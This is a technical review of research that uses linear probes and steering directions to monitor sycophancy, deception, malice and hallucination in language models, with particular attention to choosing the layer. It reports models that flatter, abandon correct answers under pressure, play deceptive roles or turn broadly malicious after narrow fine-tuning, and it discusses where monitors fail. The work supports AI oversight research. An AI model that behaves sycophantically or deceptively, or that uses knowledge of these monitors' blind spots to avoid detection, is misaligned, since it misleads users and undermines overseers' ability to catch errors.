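In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07, and each direction identified its own behaviour with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was distinct from both in every layer. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, while genuine agreement and praise changed by about 1 point at most. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, where the researchers didn't first check what the model knew, the intended behaviour still changed 4.5 times as much as the others.

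A single "sycophancy" direction can work even if these behaviours are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with Nora Belrose's result that when the labels lump several behaviours together, the difference of means still overlaps with the direction for each of them. This overlap is convenient for steering but a problem for a monitor, because an answer that opens with lavish praise and then gives the correct fact could trigger the same alert as one that endorses a false claim.

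*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a direction with this kind of fault. The researchers built it from casually worded prompts, under which the model agreed sycophantically 93 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent under neutral wording. Steering against the direction also reduced agreement with correct statements about difficult facts, by 30 per cent under neutral wording and 3 per cent under casual wording. They concluded that the direction captured agreement in general. A direction for sycophancy probably needs genuine agreement among its negative examples, as Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction had, and the standard trait procedure doesn't guarantee this.

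A different form of sycophancy is abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the TruthfulQA questions and then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 41 per cent of its correct answers and Llama 52 per cent.

Linear probes on Gemma's residual stream distinguished backing down from standing firm with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. Probes on individual attention heads varied much more in accuracy, and only a few, in the middle layers, were accurate. These heads attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt. Steering them was also the most effective intervention, cutting Llama's rate of backing down to 25 per cent but Gemma's only to 34 per cent. The sycophancy direction overlapped little with "truthful"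 directions from earlier work. A monitor for false statements and a monitor for backing down may therefore catch different errors, even though backing down produces a false statement.

The 99.6 per cent result is less impressive if the probe has access to the reply, because the text alone can show that the model is backing down. In the paper's example, the model opens its second answer with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies".

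### Do probes add anything to reading the text?

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested this directly in four models that write out their reasoning. Each conversation ended with a science question and a wrong answer suggested by the user. In one, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events typical of plate boundaries. The model was reasoning towards the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards the user's suggestion.

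To find such turning points, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If the share of correct final answers was much lower after the sentence, that sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor". Duszenko then tested how well a linear probe could detect anchors from the activation at the end of the sentence, and how well a second classifier could detect them from word frequencies alone. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In the table, a sentence counts as an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 20 points.

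| Model | Probe | Word frequencies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The probe clearly helped in only one model. For sentences with larger effects (at least 50 points), the Qwen probes were 3 to 5 points ahead. Duszenko suggests that the Falcon probe did badly because Falcon also stores information in components outside the residual stream, which the probe didn't read. Word counts are also a weak baseline. A language model that read the reasoning might well beat them, and perhaps the Llama probe as well.

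Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a much larger advantage for activations. They had Gemma-2 act out three kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations, agreeing in order to keep the peace, win approval or avoid conflict. GPT-4o-mini identified the kind from the answers with 57.8 per cent accuracy, while linear probes on Gemma-2's activations reached 100 per cent at every layer tested. But each kind had its own system prompt, which GPT-4o-mini never saw, and the probes could have recognised traces of it. When only the situations created pressure to agree, probes still reached 96.7 per cent, although they may have recognised the type of situation rather than the kind of sycophancy.

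More encouragingly, probes trained on one set-up were up to 81.7 per cent accurate on the other after Jain and colleagues removed a constant shift caused by the system prompts. The three kinds also shared one dominant direction and differed only in smaller components. This is consistent with the idea that a single direction can help detect sycophancy without revealing why the model agreed.

Successful steering doesn't show that a monitor should use the same direction, either. A monitor needs the direction along which a behaviour normally varies, but steering along other directions can also change the behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with directions for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, that weren't built to target sycophancy. On philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, three critical roles achieved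 on average 68 per cent of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy direction in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 per cent in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role directions were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one. In Qwen, even random directions of the same strength reduced sycophancy somewhat.

### Malice: where the "evil" direction comes from

The "evil" trait covers a model that seeks to harm or manipulate people and enjoys their suffering. Few chatbots behave like this unprompted, so the direction might be an artefact of the role-play. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for it in saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from throughout pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. A model doesn't follow system prompts at that stage, so they instead described a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's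 wallet.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working "evil" direction after just 0.22 per cent of pretraining. It could have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The early direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, but adding it to the finished chat model still made the answers more malicious. The sycophancy direction also appeared early. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most early directions also worked in the chat version, but the evil directions had almost no effect there unless they were extracted late in pretraining. The researchers didn't trace hallucination, which might well develop differently, since fabricating when unsure depends on some difference between facts the model has learned and facts it hasn't.

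They also sorted the malicious text behind the direction into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, in response to a wounded ego, in the service of an ideal, and for pleasure. Harm from a wounded ego or for an ideal was rare throughout, while harm for pleasure became more common early in training. This partly reflects the prompts, which asked for cruelty. A monitor built this way might detect gleeful cruelty well but detect harm poorly when the model believes it is doing right.

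Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a malicious direction using a different method. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car maintenance advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then checked which of its 2.1 million directions became more active after training on the bad examples, and steered the model with the leading candidates to see which caused malicious answers.

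The most effective direction, called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in its activity after training separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It could also give an early warning, because it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. The usual tests did not detect misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

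Steering with the toxic persona direction made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. Steering with a different direction, associated with sarcasm and satire, did increase them. Malice and inaccuracy can therefore vary separately in the same model, so a low score for malice does not guarantee that an answer is true.

### New datasets and new roles

A trait direction built from a few dozen prompts is useful only if it works on other kinds of text. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this for deception and sycophancy with Llama 3.2-3B in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They extended an idea Anthropic calls the "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with how closely a model keeps to its usual helpful character.

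They had the model play several roles for each trait. For deception, the harmful roles included a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and the harmless ones included a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages varied most. The leading direction, found without labels, separated harmful roles from harmless ones. It also detected the behaviour better than chance on five unseen datasets for deception and five for sycophancy.

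Next they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Probes that used only an activation's position along the three leading role directions usually transferred better than probes that used the whole activation. They sometimes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, which is acceptable if the full probes had learned quirks of that dataset. For sycophancy, the datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each but poorly between them. This is further evidence that the word covers more than one behaviour. The test sets contained only 22 to 201 items, so any single comparison is uncertain. Mahadik and Skapars suggest that the approach might extend to hallucination, but they don't know how to choose suitable roles for it. It is harder to think of a role that represents honest error than one that represents flattery.

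Changing the role the model is playing is a harder test. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracted the same traits while models played different characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the character, and the differences affected how well probes worked. A monitor calibrated on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when the model shifts into another character. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), directions for a model's preferences and for true and false statements also depend on the character being played.

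### Scoring prompts for the risk of fabrication

Imran and Chatterjee's *Persona-Vector Routing* uses the hallucination direction to decide when to steer a model. The system projects the activation at the answer onset, the last token of the prompt, onto the direction, and a small classifier turns the projection into a risk score before the model starts its answer. The model answers normally if the risk is low; otherwise, the system steers the activations away from hallucination while the model writes.

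With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.6 to 51.2 per cent, which reduced wrong answers by about a fifth. The average response time also fell by about 8 per cent, most likely because the answers became shorter, since steering adds a little computation to each token. Mistral-7B showed smaller gains on TruthfulQA and on a set of medical questions.

These figures measure the performance of the whole system, not how well the score picks out risky prompts. If steering corrected a fifth of errors wherever it was applied and otherwise did no harm, steering every answer would produce the same improvement without a risk score. A useful test would be to compare these results with steering the same number of randomly chosen prompts. If the prompts chosen by the score improved much more, the direction would be predicting errors.

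The choice of test also makes the result harder to interpret. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA are mostly misconceptions, so a direction for fabrication should have little to detect. Steering may have raised the score by making the model more cautious in general. The prompts used to suppress fabrication ask the model to admit uncertainty, so steering towards them should make such admissions more common. If the grading accepts "I don't know" as correct, accuracy can rise without the model giving more correct facts.

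Imran and Chatterjee's system also reads the direction from the prompt, before the model answers, whereas the standard procedure averages activations over the words of an answer. Reading it this early would often be too soon to detect sycophancy. Duszenko's probes were only 55 to 68 per cent accurate at the same point. Fabrication may be easier to predict, because the prompt already contains the name or topic that the model doesn't know.

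The case for using a trait direction to predict factual errors is therefore weak so far. It is most plausible for errors like the invented study of night shifts, where the model lacks a fact and supplies one anyway. Even there, semantic entropy probes have an advantage, because Kossen and colleagues trained them on uncertainty that the model showed without being told to fabricate. For misconceptions and other sincere mistakes, a probe trained on graded answers at least has examples of those errors in its training data. A trait direction needs only 200 answers and no fact-checking, so it is an easy baseline to build. To show that it is more than a baseline, researchers would have to test it on freely written answers, report its AUROC beside that of a trained probe, and count fabrications separately from sincere mistakes.

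## Why the signal is stronger at some layers than others

A direction comes from one layer, and the choice of layer affects how well the direction detects errors. On prewritten answers, Lee and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Probes at the last layer therefore rank a false and a true answer in the wrong order about 70 per cent more often than probes at the best layer.

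The table below lists layers that researchers have read for different purposes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) looked for the best layer for three behaviours in one model. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) gave models questions followed by a right or wrong one-token answer. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) detected sycophantic replies. The last row is Obeso and colleagues' token-by-token monitor.

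| Source | Model | Label | Tokens read | Layer | Relative depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | False or true answer | Last | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | Measured best |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | False or true answer | Last | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Measured best |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | False or true answer | Last | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | Measured best |
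| Marín | LLaMA-2 13B | Wrong or right token | Last | 14 of 40 | 0.35 | Measured best |
| Marín | Mistral 7B | Wrong or right token | Last | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | Measured best |
| Marín | StableLM-2 1.6B | Wrong or right token | Last | 5 of 24 | 0.21 | Measured best |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Deception | Average over answer | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Measured best |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | High stakes | Average over user's message | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Measured best |
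| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | Average over reply | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | Measured best |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | Reply | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | Fixed in advance |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama models | Invented details | Every token | Set by depth | 0.95 | Fixed in advance |

All the measured layers lie at depths between 0.21 and 0.64, so none is in the last third of a model. Layer 19 appears twice for sycophancy, but Bohacek and colleagues used it because no other layer of that model had a public sparse autoencoder, which their main method required. Obeso and colleagues' monitor works well at a depth of 0.95, so late layers can also hold a useful signal.

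The studies differ in model, text, token position and label, so we can't tell from the table alone why the layers differ. Bajwa and Poesio's study is the most helpful because it uses one model and one method throughout.

### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio built a different kind of contrast for each behaviour:

- **Deception.** They took 306 true facts, removed the last five words of each, and presented the rest as the assistant's answer. The system prompt described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", was the same in both cases.
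- **High stakes.** Users asked for help in serious or trivial situations, such as assessing whether a dam might fail or designing a park.
- **Sycophancy.** Using data from Vennemeyer and colleagues, they had a user who claimed to be a professor state a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany. The assistant either agreed with a false belief or gave the true answer.

To choose a layer, they averaged each example's activations over the relevant tokens and computed the difference of means at each of the 32 layers. They kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. At that layer they trained five probes, which used either the difference of means or logistic regression and either the last token or all the tokens. One probe learned which tokens to weight most. They chose the layers for steering in a separate search.

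| Behaviour | Best detection layer | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, new data | Best steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 | 6–10 |

These AUROCs are for the best of the five probes on each test. At low false-positive rates, the drop on new data is worse than the AUROCs show. At a rate of 1 per cent, the best sycophancy probe caught 86 per cent of cases on familiar topics and 20 per cent on arithmetic.

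Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best layer is later for more complex behaviours. Their deception examples differ in only one instruction, whereas sycophancy depends on how a reply relates to the truth, and stakes depend on the whole situation. But their layer search averaged over all tokens, which suits some behaviours better than others. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging diluted the signal, and probes on the last token did better. A search using the last token might have picked a different layer for sycophancy.

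### Working out the relevant fact

Probes may detect wrong answers poorly at early layers because the model has not yet retrieved anything to compare the answer with. Marín's experiment gives some support for this. One of its 300 questions asks which number to dial for an ambulance in the US and is followed by either "911" or "999". In LLaMA-2 13B, the activations for right and wrong answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 at the input. This fell to 0.49 at a relative depth of 0.35, where a linear probe was also most accurate (85 per cent), and rose to 0.94 at the last layer. Right and wrong answers shifted the activation by almost the same distance but in different directions. When neither answer depended on a fact, the similarity fell only to 0.59.

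The similarity of 0.99 at the input is odd, because an activation there contains only the token's own vector, and different tokens should have clearly different vectors. The last token may often have been the same in both versions. If so, the experiment did not compare the right and wrong answers themselves.

Marín also found no signal in a fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, and suggested that models need about 1.6 billion parameters before they process facts this way. That threshold seems unlikely, because Lee and colleagues tested 25 models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, and those under 2 billion still had AUROCs of roughly 0.86 to 0.91. Marín's probe gave a valid result at only one layer of Qwen2, so a technical problem could plausibly explain the missing signal instead.

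If a model needs a certain amount of computation to retrieve a fact, relative depth may be a poor guide between models of different sizes. Bajwa and Poesio compare their layers with those from two earlier studies of 80-layer models with 70 billion parameters. The earlier studies read deception at layer 22 and high stakes at layer 31, while Bajwa and Poesio used layers 12 and 20 in a smaller model. The larger models' layers are later by number but earlier by relative depth (0.28 and 0.39, compared with 0.38 and 0.63). The earlier studies used somewhat different selection methods, so size may not be the only reason.

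This explanation accounts for the signal's rise but not its later fall. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information from the middle layers could in principle remain readable at the last layer.

### Predicting the next word

The last layer's activation is used to predict the next token, which may depend little on whether the previous statement was true. After "Dial: 999", for example, the next token could be a full stop whether or not 999 is the right number. If late layers mainly prepare the next token, they may make the signal for truth harder to read.

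In the three models where Marín found a signal, probe accuracy fell from 79–85 per cent at the peak to 72–76 per cent at the last layer. None of these drops was statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.10–0.12). Lee and colleagues' data are more convincing because the last layer did worse on average on all three of their datasets.

Marín also examined late layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation, as though the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives a score for every possible next token. If a is the score for the right answer and b the score for the wrong one, then

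κ = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

is the right answer's share of the probability that the two receive. A value of 0.5 means no preference. After a wrong answer, κ fell as low as 0.08 in both LLaMA-2 and Mistral, at relative depths of 0.85 and 0.91. Marín describes this as "active suppression" of the right answer.

After a right answer, κ rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. A simpler interpretation is therefore that the late layers gave more probability to the most recent input token after both right and wrong answers, which could happen even if the model did not represent which answer was right. Marín acknowledges that the effect resembles confirmation bias. Under either interpretation, late activations depend heavily on particular words, which is consistent with their being less useful for detecting truth.

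Late layers might instead be a good place to detect sycophancy, because the behaviour is the choice of answer itself. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 64 per cent of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed little preference between the correct answer and the user's in the early layers. Runs with and without the opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer scored higher.

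Wang and colleagues tested whether these late activations caused the sycophancy with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Copying an activation from a run without the user's opinion into one that included it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent. The reverse patch raised sycophancy to 47 per cent on questions where the user had given no opinion.

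But they patched only layer 32 of Llama, which is its last layer, and layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. At that depth, little computation remains except turning the activation into a word, so swapping the activation largely swaps the answer. The patch would probably have worked no matter which layer the opinion first affected. To find that layer, they would have needed to patch earlier layers too. The logit lens has a similar limitation, since it detects only information that the final output step can already use. A trained probe might find signs of sycophancy much earlier.

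The advantage of late layers seems even larger in a study of personas. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three models statements that did or didn't match 14 political, ethical and personality profiles. The activations for matching and non-matching statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. For statements about agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the two groups' centres rose from 0.4 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31.

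Much of this increase may only reflect activations growing larger as layers add to them. A silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and can't exceed 1, rose more modestly, from 0.50 to 0.79. Cintas and colleagues trained no probe and measured separation only along the directions of greatest variance, which tend to miss small signals such as the one for hallucination. The study therefore shows where differences in viewpoint become prominent, but a probe may be able to detect them at much earlier layers. It didn't cover sycophancy or malice.

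### Labels that depend on the truth

A probe should be able to detect lavish praise from the words alone, but detecting agreement with a false claim requires some information about what is true. The best layer would therefore depend on the label. The two studies of sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are useful to compare because they labelled very different things.

Bohacek and colleagues had the model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They trained linear probes to distinguish the most sycophantic replies, the neutral ones and the most dismissive ones. Accuracy was nearly the same at all 11 layers they tested:

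| Layer | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.959 |

The sycophantic replies were easy to recognise, and some addressed the user with titles such as "Most Illustrious Leader". On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model judge gave the most sycophantic replies an average of 4.00 for flattery but only 0.96 for agreeing with the user's beliefs. The selected sparse autoencoder features also correlated with flattery (0.75) but hardly at all with agreement (0.03). A probe could therefore do well by recognising extravagant wording, which was already possible at layer 5.

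In Bajwa and Poesio's data, by contrast, 29 per cent of the candid replies were genuine agreements with a user who was right. These read just like sycophantic replies, so a probe has to do more than recognise agreement. The probe's best layer was 19, which fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement separate in later layers.

Bajwa and Poesio didn't test their probes on genuine agreements separately, but a rough calculation shows how well a probe could score by detecting only whether the reply repeats the user's claim. It would rank sycophantic replies above the 71 per cent of candid replies that correct the user, and tie them with the other 29 per cent. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The best probe scored well above this on familiar topics, at 0.976. On arithmetic, however, the five probes scored between 0.80 and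 0.88, so recognising repetition might explain most of their success there, if the share of genuine agreements was similar.

A second shortcut matters more for factual errors. Every sycophantic reply in these data is false and every candid reply is true, so a probe that detected false statements would get a perfect score even without using the user's opinion. Layer 19 may simply be a good layer for detecting false replies, whether or not they are sycophantic. To test this, researchers would need to include false replies that disagree with the user, such as an assistant "correcting" a professor who was right.

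The high-stakes result is hard to explain this way. The wording often makes the stakes obvious ("Lives are at stake"), yet the best layer was 20, the latest of the three. Bajwa and Poesio point out that these examples were much longer, with a median of 58 tokens to read compared with six for deception. The amount of text the model has to combine may matter as much as whether the label depends on the truth.

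### Traces of the instruction

When a prompt tells the model how to behave, as the prompts used to find trait directions do, a probe may detect the instruction instead of the behaviour. Because the instruction is already in the text, the probe can detect it before the model has done much processing, which could make an early layer look best.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes are open to this objection. The probes use activations only from the answer, which had the same wording in both conditions, but attention carries information forward from the system prompt. A high score may therefore mean that the activation encodes the word "deceptive", even if the model has no plan to deceive.

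Results on new data are consistent with this. The best AUROC was 0.992 when the two versions again differed only in the system prompt, but 0.706 when honest and deceptive characters had the same prompt and gave different answers. Traces of the system prompt may also explain why Jain and colleagues' probes did equally well at every layer.

However, Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe, trained on the same kind of paired instructions in Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.964 on the test where theirs scored 0.706. So training on such instructions can produce a direction that also detects deceptive answers, at least in a larger model. A more direct test would compare the layers at which probes detect the same behaviour with and without a prompt that asks for it. If the early signal appeared only with the prompt, it would probably come from the instruction.

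### Picking the best of many noisy layers

Some of the differences between layers are probably noise. If a researcher tests 32 equally good layers on a small dataset, one will still score highest by chance, and its score will overstate how well it detects hallucination. A different layer might score highest on another dataset.

Chance could account for all the variation between layers in Bohacek and colleagues' results. They split their data into five parts and tested on each in turn. Accuracy at a single layer typically varied by about 0.03 from part to part, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.013 in the average. If all 11 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.04 between the best and worst layers, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.028. The errors aren't independent, because every layer was tested on the same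 replies, but the data give little reason to prefer layer 13 to layer 25.

The way Bajwa and Poesio chose the early layer for deception also makes it look less meaningful. AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and reached 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so under their rule they chose layer 12, the earlier of the two. A monitor at layer 19, which they chose for sycophancy, would have detected deception almost as well on the same data. The three behaviours may therefore differ more in how early the signal becomes readable than in where it peaks.

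Noise can't explain all the differences between layers. Lee and colleagues found that their selection procedure inflated scores by at most 0.010. This is about the size of the difference between their best and middle layers, but much smaller than the difference of 0.034 between their best and last layers. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, all five layers from 17 to 21 scored above 0.93. These results suggest that there is a band of good layers in the middle of the model rather than one correct layer.

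The evidence best supports a signal that strengthens over the first half of the model and weakens modestly towards the end, at least for prewritten factual answers. Retrieving facts and preparing the next token are plausible causes, but no experiment here isolates either one. The exact layer numbers in the first table are much less reliable.

### The gap between detection and steering layers

The best layer for detecting a behaviour may be a poor place to change it. To find the best steering layers, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the transcript's tokens at one layer at a time, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. They scored each layer by the probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

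effect = (D with steering − D without) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D without)

For example, suppose D rises from −0.6 to −0.1 under steering, and is 0.4 for transcripts that really show the behaviour. The effect is 0.5. They then chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

For high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, while detection worked best at layers 20 and 19, respectively. This is probably because steering acts only through the layers that follow it, so an early change has more opportunity to influence the output. A probe benefits from being placed later because it can use what the earlier layers have already computed.

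These steering layers are the best ones for changing the model's verdict on a transcript, but not necessarily for changing its own behaviour. On new high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering moved the verdict by more than the difference between the two classes (an effect of 1.34). But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge's rating of how seriously it treated the situation rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, one setting raised the judge's rating from about 1 to 9.7, but it also moved the verdict in the wrong direction and made the replies barely coherent.

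None of the studies above compares the detection of hallucination, sycophancy and malice layer by layer in a single model. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) come closest in *SYNC*, which gives steering layers for all three traits in two models. They steered at one layer at a time and measured how well this separated responses with the trait from responses without it. They made one set of steering directions by averaging activations, as in the standard trait procedure, and another by training each direction to make responses with the trait more likely.

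| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B, averaged | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Mistral-7B, averaged | Mistral-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 14 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

With averaged directions, the layers chosen for the three traits are close together in both models. But how the direction is made can matter more than the trait, since training the direction instead of averaging moved Mistral's hallucination layer from 11 to 2. Wicaksana and colleagues also didn't let two traits share a layer, so some traits may not have received their best one. They don't report scores for the layers they didn't choose, so layer 14 could be much better than layer 12 for hallucination or almost the same.

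A layer that works for monitoring a trait therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it to detect factual errors. Suppose a developer already monitors sycophancy at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and wants to catch invented studies like the one on night shifts. Layer 12 is a reasonable place to start because it is close to Lee and colleagues' best layer for prewritten answers. But the developer still needs to collect answers that the model wrote itself, check them against outside sources, and compare layer 12 with the other layers on those answers.

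## Choosing a layer or combining several

The best layer of Llama-3.1-8B for detecting hallucination can differ between sets of answers. On prewritten answers, Lee and colleagues found that it was layer 14 for TruthfulQA, 12 for HaluEval-Dialogue and 13 for FaithDial. Other studies found larger shifts. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models at the last token of the prompt. The median best relative depth was 0.58 for trivia, 0.69 for school mathematics and 0.83 for medical questions. It also rose with model size, from 0.68 in the smallest model to 0.83 in the largest. The best layer's distance from the last layer varied less across the models, from 9 to 11 layers, but ranged from 9 to 15 across the subjects.

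The choice of layer can be unstable even within one dataset. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) split each dataset into five parts and chose the best layer five times, leaving out a different part each time. All five choices agreed in only four of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, every choice was a different layer.

### How the choice inflates the score

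Picking the best layer on the test data can noticeably inflate the AUROC. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 200 incorrect and 200 correct answers. Each layer's measured AUROC will typically be off by about 0.02 by chance. If these deviations were independent across layers, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.845.

Real layers share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. In tests of what models know about the letters in words, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing the best of twelve layers inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 compared with using a layer chosen on separate data. In *Grounding Probes*, choosing among 84 combinations of other settings inflated AUROC by only 0.002 on a test set of 2,700 answers. Inflation of this size matters a great deal when two probes differ by 0.01, but hardly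 matters for a result like Aiersilan's, where probes at the best layer beat the sampling methods by at least 0.367.

To avoid using the test set to choose a layer, researchers usually cross-validate on the training data. They split the training set into parts, fit a probe at each layer on all but one part, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then choose the layer with the best average score. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layers this way.

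A developer with few labels for a new kind of question can use labels from other datasets to choose a layer. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this with six question-answering datasets. To choose a layer for one dataset, it fits a mean-difference direction at every layer on 70 per cent of each of the other five, scores it on the remaining 30 per cent, and keeps the layer with the best average AUROC. This assumes that a good layer for the other five is also good for the sixth, which is doubtful because trivia questions differ from medical ones.

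### Choosing a layer without labels

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to choose a layer from the activations alone. Their method uses intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set of points. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Activations with 4,096 numbers may likewise lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

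To estimate the dimension at one layer, the method takes one activation from each answer. For each activation, it finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are evenly spread in d dimensions, at least locally, then

P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

The median ratio is 2^(1/d). It is 2 for points along a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. In high dimensions, a point's closest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The method fits d to all the ratios.

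When Wang and colleagues plotted this estimate of dimension against depth, they usually saw one peak in the middle layers and another, often higher, near the output. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late one reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares to predict its next token. They therefore choose the first peak, but to avoid small early bumps, they skip a peak if the dimension then rises steadily for the next few layers (usually up to seven) and ends higher than the peak.

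For example, suppose the dimension at successive layers is 8, 11, 10, 13, 15, 18, 16, 14, 17 and 22, and the rule compares each peak with the next three layers. The peak at 11 fails because the dimension rises to 15 within those layers. The peak at 18 passes because the next three values are all lower, so the rule selects that layer even though the dimension later reaches 22.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule with six other criteria. They used each criterion to pick a layer, then trained a small neural network on that layer's activations to detect wrong answers. The table shows the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with activations taken from either the last token of the answer or the last token of its first sentence.

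| Layer chosen | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Lowest loss of a trained probe on validation data | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Straightest path from token to token | 0.697 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
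| Variance spread over the most directions | 0.686 | 0.821 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
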